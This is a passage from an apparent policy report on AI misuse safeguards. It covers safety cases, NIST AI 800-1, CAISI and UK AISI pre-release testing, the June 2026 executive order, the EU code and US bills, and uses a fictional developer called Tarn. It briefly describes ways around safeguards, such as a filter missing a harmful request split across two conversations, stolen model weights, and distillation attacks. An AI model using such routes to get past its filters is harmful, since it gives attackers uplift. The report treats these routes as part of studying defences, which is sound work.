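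In Tarn's case, the model without safeguards saves an amateur 150 days of work. Suppose that 20 of the 100 answers account for 100 of those days. An amateur could get only those 20 answers, which would take 20 days at the improved safeguards' rate of one answer a day, and do everything else without the model. The attack would then take 120 days instead of 150, and more than eight people would persist that long. The experts who review the assumptions might notice this, but their assessment is the only evidence in the example that the assumptions are conservative.

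The paper calls its uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advises caution when a safety case is very sensitive to the model's details. It argues that an uncertain model is still generally better than none. It also warns against being too conservative, since estimates that always predict disaster would burden companies and amount to "crying wolf".

This defence is reasonable if developers use the model mainly to compare safeguards. Tarn can be fairly confident that safeguards that take attackers 100 days to get past are much better than those that take 10, because that holds for a wide range of guesses about how patient attackers are. It can't be confident that the true value of its $8 million estimate is below $10 million.

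The method also suits some threats better than others. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, when there are many routes to the harm, or when the harm comes too quickly for the developer to respond. Cyberattacks often meet at least the last two conditions. An amateur's biological attack would probably take much longer to prepare, which gives the developer more time. For threats with many routes, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless work, on the theory that users who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

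### Comparison with NIST AI 800-1

NIST AI 800-1 recommends many of the same elements. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to justify their mitigations and release decisions but doesn't specify a format, so the justification could be one paragraph or a full safety case.

Without a set format, a developer can produce every document on NIST's list and still leave a gap in its reasoning. Tarn could file a summary of its red-teaming, an estimate of risk and a decision to release, and a reader might not be able to tell how the red-teaming led to the decision. A safety case sets out the evidence for each claim, so a critic can see that Tarn's conclusion depends on the figure of eight people and ask where that figure came from.

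NIST is also more flexible about the limit itself, allowing a developer's risk tolerance to change, for example if the model's expected benefits increase. This is sensible in principle, since a more useful model may justify more risk, but a developer with disappointing test results could pass simply by raising its tolerance. In the UK example, the developer converts its risk levels into numbers first, before it has test results.

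NIST AI 800-1 addresses theft better than the UK safety case does. The UK safety case includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place, but the evidence for it is thin, consisting of the developer's own policies and a judgment that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them. If someone stole the model's weights, the 100 days that Tarn's safeguards add to an attacker's work would fall to almost nothing. A developer that uses the UK method would still need NIST's objective on unauthorised access, or something like it, to support the claim.

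NIST's advice is closest to that of Clymer and colleagues on what happens when a weakness becomes public. NIST advises developers to consider whether they would learn of the weakness before the public does, and whether they could fix it quickly. Clymer and colleagues ask the same question but require the answer as a number of days or months, which the developer can then test in a drill.

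## How do government testers help developers directly?

Government testers help a developer by examining its model, often before release, and privately reporting what they find. CAISI does most of this work in the United States, and UK AISI does it in Britain. Developers take part voluntarily, and neither body can make them fix anything. Testers can help more than a published guideline because they work on one particular model and may know secrets about weapons and attackers.

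### From the agreement to the retest

The process starts with an agreement, because a developer won't hand over an unreleased model without some promise about who will see it. CAISI made its first agreements in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. These agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service.

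The developer then gives the testers access, often to a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. In Tarn's mock hospital attacks, the success rate was 17% without safeguards and 9% with them. Testers with only the finished product would see the 9% rate and couldn't tell whether the model lacked a skill or its safeguards were blocking it. Anyone who stole the weights or found a way around the filter would get the version that succeeded 17% of the time. The testers also need the finished product to check whether the filter works.

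CAISI's staff then test the model, and specialists from other agencies may join them. The agreements also cover further assessment after release, when users may have found new ways to get more out of the model.

The last three steps are the private report, the fix and the retest. When NIST announced its newest agreements in May 2026, it mentioned "information-sharing" and "voluntary product improvements" but did not explain how a finding leads to a fix. Suppose the testers discover that Tarn's filter misses a harmful request if the user splits it between two conversations. A useful report would include examples that get past the filter, so that Tarn can reproduce the problem. Tarn would retrain the filter, and the testers would try the old examples along with some new ones, since Tarn might otherwise pass by blocking only the examples it had received. Anthropic and the government's nuclear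 specialists went through several such rounds when they built their classifier.

Keeping the report private makes sense while attackers can still exploit the weakness, because publishing it would help them. There is less reason for secrecy once the developer has fixed the problem. But if the report stays private, Tarn could also decide that the fix is too expensive and release the model anyway, and the public might never know.

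### What a guideline can't provide

Government testers can tell Tarn what is wrong with its filter, whereas NIST AI 800-1 can only give general advice, such as to hire a red team. Testers also see each new model as it arrives, but a guideline becomes outdated between revisions, and NIST last revised its draft in January 2025.

Government testers' access to classified information probably matters more. CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. NIST says evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through the taskforce. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments.

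Suppose Tarn's model explains how to get past a difficult step in making a nerve agent. Tarn's chemists can judge whether the explanation is correct. A tester with the right clearance can also compare it with what governments know about where real attackers get stuck.

If Tarn's staff lack clearances, though, the tester might be able to tell them only that the answer is worrying, not why. Tarn would then have to guess how much to block. It could block too narrowly and miss the same question in different words, or too broadly and turn away chemistry students. The nuclear specialists avoided this problem by giving Anthropic indicators that its staff were allowed to see.

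NIST says the agreements are also meant to give the government a clear understanding of what AI can do and of the state of international competition. Some tests may therefore answer the government's questions rather than the developer's.

### The US agreements

According to MeriTalk, CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both, but NIST did not describe the new terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers gained or lost access.

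On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies with agreements to five. Meta was not among them. The Congressional Research Service later pointed out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had not covered every frontier company and had not provided for public transparency about the tests. The May agreements partly addressed the gap in company coverage.

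By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. If all of these came after the first agreements, it averaged about two a month. The total is hard to interpret because an evaluation could be an afternoon of automated questions or several weeks of work by specialists, and one model might account for several evaluations. NIST did not say how many evaluations had led a developer to change anything.

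### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to set up a second route for testing models before release, this one led by security agencies and the Treasury. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes months of debate within the administration between officials worried about cyberattacks and others worried about slowing the industry. The final order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from a reported 90 in earlier drafts.

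Under the White House order, Tarn would first ask the government whether its new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this, after consulting other officials, by comparing the model's cyber capabilities with a classified threshold. If the model is covered, Tarn can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners, which Tarn and the government choose together, might be security firms, or companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to repair their systems.

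The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If Tarn gave its partners the model 60 days before the public release, the government could have 90 days' notice of that release.

This part of the order does not authorise any licence, permit or other mandatory approval. If the NSA found on day 20 that Tarn's model could shut down a power grid, the order would not allow it to stop the release. The agencies must protect the model's confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property, but they have to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer could hand over its best model and receive little feedback.

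Thirty days is also a short time to test a model, fix it and test it again. If the testers took two weeks and Tarn took ten days to retrain its filter, less than a week would remain for the retest. The Congressional Research Service listed three possible gaps in the scheme: the review might be too short, major developers might decline to take part, and the criteria for covered models might be too narrow.

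The classified benchmark measures only cyber skills, so the criteria would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. Developers who want government help with chemical or biological risks still have to rely mainly on CAISI's agreements.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better able to resist pressure from a developer than from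 the NSA.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order has none. This seems right, because early access to a powerful hacking model is valuable. Without criteria, a rural hospital cannot know whether it could qualify, and nobody can tell whether officials are favouring large or well-connected firms.

### How far the government has carried out the order

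The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to design the testing framework and seem to have met the deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had finalised it. According to WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed this to CBS News and said a meeting with companies would follow, but gave no details of the framework's contents.

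The administration had not said who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. It had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could train their models on published questions, which would spoil the test, and attackers could learn which skills worry the government most. But the government could publish the procedure, including the timetable, the way to challenge a decision and the rules for choosing partners, without revealing any questions.

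Meanwhile, the administration restricted some models by other means. It forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask what its policy was. They called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if they could suddenly lose access to American ones.

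CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Anthropic had one of the two oldest testing agreements, so cooperating with testers doesn't protect a company from later restrictions.

These restrictions make it harder to claim that testing is voluntary. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its foreign users may feel unable to refuse a request for access. It may also hesitate to show officials a model's most alarming abilities, since officials could use the results against the developer. In June, analysts raised a similar concern about the order, telling the Hindustan Times that companies might worry about security officials judging a model risky and slowing its release. A public rule on how officials may use test results would help with both problems.

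The Congressional Research Service noted that the order also relies on existing budgets and leaves the resources for the benchmarking unclear.

### UK AISI, and what the two bodies can afford

UK AISI does similar work for many of the same companies, and has an agreement with CAISI to share research and model testing. Transformer judges UK AISI more effective than CAISI, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI with finding several weaknesses in recent models and credit CAISI with none. This evidence is suggestive but not very strong, because CAISI may have reported weaknesses that the companies couldn't describe in public, especially if it found them in classified tests.

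The British institute also appears to have more influence inside its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyberattacks, and contributes to regulation. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. British testers therefore have fairly direct access to ministers and intelligence officials, although developers can ignore them.

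Money is another difference. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. CAISI will spread the loan over two years, so it has about $15 million this year.

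Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The two ratios probably differ because the Associated Press leaves out the loan. The reports roughly agree on UK AISI's funding, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million.

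CAISI's budget limits the tests it can run. If it had spent its whole $10 million a year on testing from August 2024 to May 2026, its 40 evaluations would have cost about $440,000 each. The true figure must be lower, because CAISI also writes guidelines and works on standards, though other agencies contribute some staff time. CAISI can't afford the large laboratory trials that would best measure biological uplift. Paying 1,000 novices $5,000 each would take half of its annual appropriation, not counting laboratory costs.

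Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit testing experts because they can easily earn more in private companies. He agreed that CAISI would benefit from more resources. The centre does have some very good people, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But a small office can test only a limited number of models at once, and developers tend to want answers in the few weeks before a release.

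### Political limits on CAISI

Transformer's article described CAISI as "sidelined" rather than under threat. The article's evidence included three events from spring 2026, all supported by other reporting.

In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked there. Most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a company that builds them, so a rule against hiring people from those companies would exclude many of the best candidates.

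In May, the announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the government's website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that an error message replaced it, followed later by a link to CAISI's home page. People familiar with the matter later told the Hindustan Times that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed the executive order. The agreements seem to have remained in effect, since CAISI continued to test models.

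In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman, asked about the halt, did not explain it but said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. In August, members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped. In November, three months after the administration had finished the testing framework, the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing, so a pause that officials had presented as temporary was starting to look permanent.

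The halt in publication affects outsiders more than developers. Tarn would still get its private report, but a hospital deciding whether to buy Tarn's model would not get a public one, and independent researchers could no longer check CAISI's methods. Developers also lose CAISI's public assessments of their competitors' models, which they could compare with their own results.

CAISI also had little say in the restrictions on Anthropic's models. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the technical facts and later met with Anthropic. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

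Fall resigned in July after three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), a Commerce Department official said everyone had understood that his appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's new informal reporting line to the White House could lead officials to alter or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, but changes to the findings or their suppression would be hard to detect because the findings are no longer public. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about the centre.

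The administration has also given other offices similar jobs. A national security memorandum of 5 June directed the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with companies on protecting advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support. In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. None of the four leaders named in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* comes from the Commerce Department, although Commerce had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact. A developer that wants to test a new model could now reasonably contact CAISI, the NSA or the Super Intelligence Force.

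## What changes when guidance is tied to law?

Tying guidance to law gives developers a reason to follow it other than good intentions. In the European Union, developers can follow an official code to show that they are complying with the AI Act. California requires the largest developers to publish how they use national standards, but doesn't require them to use any. The US bill on this subject that has advanced furthest would give CAISI a legal mandate but leave developers free to ignore its advice. Other bills would impose obligations on developers, but Congress had passed none of them by December 2026.

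### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk. Those developers must evaluate their models, reduce the systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in a few lines and leaves the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers misuse.

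Much of the chapter resembles NIST AI 800-1. A developer that signs it agrees to describe how harm could occur, test the model, estimate the risk, add safeguards and monitor the model after release. But the chapter gives developers less choice about which risks to examine. All signatories must consider CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. For CBRN, they ask whether the model would make it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, or make an attack much worse. For cyber, they ask whether the model could enable large, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure, and whether it could find flaws and write exploits automatically.

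The chapter is also stricter about the release decision. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, similar to the capability thresholds that the GovAI researchers wanted from NIST. If the risk is unacceptable, they must not go ahead until they have reduced it. They also send a report on each model to the EU AI Office and, with some exceptions, have independent evaluators assess the model. However, they set the acceptable level of risk themselves, as developers do under NIST's guideline.

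Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code by August 2025, when the legal duties began to apply. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission mainly checks whether the signatory is keeping its commitments. A developer that hasn't signed must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. However, signing the code doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act.

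The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With a turnover of €2 billion, Tarn could be fined up to €60 million. Tarn could reject a NIST recommendation as too expensive without further consequences, but if it did the same with a measure in the EU code, it would need another good way to meet its duties.

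### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes, among other things, their approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices.

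This requires developers to explain how they use the guidance, but not to adopt it. Tarn could write that it follows NIST's advice on red-teaming but has its own method for estimating risk. Once it publishes the framework, though, it must comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A voluntary NIST practice therefore becomes enforceable against a developer that has promised to follow it. An awkward side effect is that specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones.

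SB 53 also lets California's emergency services office accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's own rules on reporting incidents, if the federal document is at least as strict. A developer could then satisfy state law by following a document that is voluntary under federal law. NIST AI 800-1 probably wouldn't qualify in its current form because its advice on reporting incidents is too loose.

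The California law also covers much less misuse than NIST's guideline. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Tarn's ransomware gang meets neither requirement, since people direct its attacks and each one causes about $10 million of harm.

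New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's text, including the clause on standards. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). An audit makes a published promise more meaningful, because the state may otherwise have no way of knowing that a developer has broken it.

A similar bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the state's Senate majority leader in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable". The bill passed a House committee without dissent but did not pass the Senate.

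### Bills that give the government's advisers a mandate

No law establishes CAISI, so a president can rename, redirect or close it. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that the committee considered in June, would require the centre's director to establish a process for voluntary agreements with developers. Under these agreements, the centre would evaluate risks that include cyber and CBRN threats, and some of the testing could be classified. CAISI already does this work, but the bill would require it to.

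The bill comes close to requiring technical assistance. It requires the director to "evaluate and improve security measures" for covered AI systems and try to reduce the risk of misuse. The threats it lists include jailbreaks, tampering with models and extracting their capabilities. But the bill doesn't entitle any particular developer to receive help. If Tarn asked for a test two weeks before a release, the centre could decline, saying it was too busy.

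There is no specific duty to publish practices for preventing misuse either. The centre would support NIST's laboratories in developing guidelines on testing AI systems and improving their security. It could publish its own evaluations but wouldn't have to, so officials could continue the publication halt they ordered in June 2026. The director would also have to assess whether developers were adopting the guidelines and what was stopping them. This modest requirement would be useful because developers can download a NIST guideline without telling NIST what they do with it.

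The bill's most important protection for developers is that the centre couldn't make their information public without their consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate their related activities. This partly answers the worry that officials might use a voluntary test against the company that agreed to it.

If the centre's tests showed that Tarn's model could help someone spread a pathogen, the bill's protection would seem to prevent a regulator from using that result to restrict the model. The regulator would have to find its own evidence. The House Science Committee text also gives the director no regulatory or enforcement authority, so the centre could only advise Tarn to delay the release.

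The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice CAISI's 2026 appropriation, but Congress would still have to provide the money. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre could also hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms, with pay as high as the vice president's, which would ease but not solve its recruitment problem. Its mandate would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

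The committee approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June by 29 votes to 0. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the AI bills it approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine them into one bill for a vote in December. There is no sign that the House has voted on H.R. 9363 since.

The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would also write CAISI into law. According to the sponsors' summary, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, the centre would develop voluntary guidelines and standards with the private sector and federal agencies. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require NIST to develop cybersecurity toolkits and the ability to run attack and defence exercises, and that it would also require safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and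 cyber threats. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) puts its standards and evaluation tools under a title that begins with the word "voluntary", although the safeguards requirement sounds stricter than the rest. Four senators introduced the bill on 26 February 2026, and it appears to be still with the Commerce Committee.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed an earlier bill, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), which would have created a similar centre. It passed the committee but never became law.

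The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced on 22 October 2026, contains the clearest duty to publish. NIST would have to publish voluntary standards and best practices for stopping distillation attacks, in which outsiders use a model's answers to copy its abilities. It would also work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to write standards for using AI in cyber defence. MeriTalk points out that NIST must publish the distillation standards within a year of establishing them but has no deadline for establishing them. The standards could help hospitals defend themselves and help Tarn protect its model, but they wouldn't cover how Tarn can stop its own users from attacking hospitals. The bill is with the House Science Committee.

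### Bills that would bind developers

The FRONTIER Act would turn some of the same advice into legal duties. Obernolte introduced it with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

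- All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a risk framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly audit.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess their safeguards continuously.

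The framework would have to explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices. That resembles California's requirement, but the bill goes further by having a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The official could draw on NIST's advice, and any advice adopted this way would become mandatory. Each violation of the reporting and verification duties could cost up to $1 million a day.

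The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk using the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's definition, but it includes helping people develop or release a cyber weapon. It excludes information that the public can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This partly addresses the problem of marginal risk, because Tarn couldn't defend its model's answers by pointing out that a rival's free model gives the same ones.

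The bill also defines how much protection is enough, which NIST AI 800-1 leaves to the developer. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. This test could be permissive. A model worth $10 billion a year to its users might pass with a 5% annual chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, because the expected annual loss would be only $5 billion.

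Both the developer and the verification organisation would apply this test. The verification organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give it a reason to be frank with the developer, even though the developer pays it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the developer could challenge the order in court. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and lifted them at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026,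 *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The act would make such interventions more predictable, but an administration might still use export controls if it gave a different reason.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but its future is uncertain. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations of these kinds on frontier developers. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

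The American AI Security Act would make government testing compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information on their training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

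A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing its model, though it could go ahead with the release if the government missed its deadline. If testing and repairs took 24 days, an extension would leave Tarn 36 days for a retest, compared with six under the voluntary order of June 2026. Tarn could no longer accept the private report and release the model unchanged.

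| Bill | What the government would do | What developers would have to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Run CAISI and offer voluntary tests | Nothing | Passed committee; no sign of a House vote |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Write voluntary guidelines and build testing tools | Follow no guideline unless they choose to | In Senate committee |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Publish voluntary security standards | Nothing | In House committee |
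| FRONTIER Act | Set minimum rules, license verifiers and issue emergency orders | Publish, report and, if large, undergo audits | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Test covered models before release | Give access and generally follow recommendations | In House committee |

Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can still veto what they pass.

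### China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Asian governments also issue guidance on these risks, most of it voluntary. In China, the national standards committee TC260 publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and for cyberattacks. The framework doesn't bind developers, but China's separate rules on generative AI services do. Japan's AI Safety Institute publishes voluntary guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems, and the country's 2025 AI law has no penalties for developers that ignore them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority helped write a voluntary governance framework for generative AI, and its Cyber Security Agency publishes guidelines on securing AI systems. South Korea is the main exception because its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a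 computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, although the maximum fine is only 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

### Should the guidance stay voluntary?

The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that good standards from CAISI and NIST would help AI spread across many industries. On this view, companies will adopt useful standards because they want their products to work and sell, and mandatory approval would mostly slow them down. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also reports industry criticism of the audits and data-sharing requirements in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

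The concern that regulation slows innovation is a stronger argument against some rules than others. Requiring NSA approval for each release could delay a developer by weeks in a fast-moving market. Requiring a company that spends $1 billion on AI to publish a framework adds little burden, especially if the company already has one. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds also exempt small developers from the framework and audit duties, though a small company that trained a large enough model would still have to publish reports on it.

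Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, is more worried about inconsistent rules than about binding ones. At a December panel covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he called for a "harmonized national approach". His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), this figure depends on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption and productivity. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied at the panel that Congress could achieve consistency by matching the strongest state protections. This would meet Schruers' request for one standard but probably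 wouldn't satisfy every company that wants a weaker one.

Another reason to prefer guidance is that an agency can revise it quickly, without going through Congress or a formal rulemaking. A detailed statute about filters could easily be out of date before it took effect. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, made a similar point about federal limits on state laws when he told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But an agency may not revise a guideline even when it can do so quickly. NIST last revised AI 800-1 in January 2025, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require an annual review of the rules for frameworks. The EU has tried to get some of the advantages of both law and guidance by putting the duties in a law and the methods in a code that officials and experts can update separately.

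The best argument for voluntary testing is probably that it encourages candour. A company that invites testers in can show them early versions, explain strange results and admit what it doesn't understand. If the same testers can block the release, the company's lawyers may tell staff to answer only the questions they are asked. H.R. 9363 seems to reflect this argument, since it keeps test information away from regulators. Supporters of binding rules can reply that a voluntary tester sees only what the company chooses to show. A law can guarantee access to the model but can't make engineers volunteer their doubts, so a government might reasonably want a confidential adviser as well as a regulator.

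Gottheimer, speaking a week after he introduced his bill, argued that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight. He said outside testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to take the government's place. His argument is strongest for CBRN risks, where one careless developer could cause enormous harm and the relevant knowledge may be secret. It doesn't show that the NSA, which specialises in signals intelligence rather than biology, is the right agency for all of this work.

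Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory third-party testing in June 2026 in response to the president's voluntary order. His support for a rule that would bind his own company deserves some weight, though Anthropic already pays for a lot of testing and might benefit if its competitors had to do the same. Competitive pressure is also the main problem with voluntary guidance, because a developer that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the delay then protects nobody.

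Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argued in September that Congress was repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm before it acted. Supporters of voluntary guidance could answer that lawmakers don't yet know which safeguards work, and that NIST itself describes its methods as "nascent". That uncertainty is a good reason not to require a particular filter or red-team score, but a much weaker reason not to require developers to let someone test their models, since testing is how lawmakers would find out what works.

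## Do developers follow the guidance?

The leading developers do much of what NIST AI 800-1 recommends, especially testing their models for dangerous capabilities and publishing results. Smaller developers and the Chinese companies that outsiders have graded do less, at least in public. There is little evidence that the guideline caused any of this, because some companies had similar practices before NIST published its first draft.

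A company can cite the guidance, act consistently with it, or change its behaviour because of it, and each needs different evidence. For example, Tarn, the fictional developer, could cite NIST in its safety policy and ignore the advice. It could also require two people to approve access to its model weights without having heard of NIST.

### Citing official guidance

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it draws on standards including ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. It also credits METR, a nonprofit evaluator, with the idea of a responsible scaling policy. OpenAI doesn't mention NIST AI 800-1 among these influences, though it doesn't claim to list them all.

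The NIST framework that OpenAI names covers AI risks in general, so citing it doesn't show whether a company follows NIST's advice on misuse. The framework is also finished, while NIST AI 800-1, the misuse guidance, still seems to be a draft, which gives companies an obvious reason to prefer the framework.

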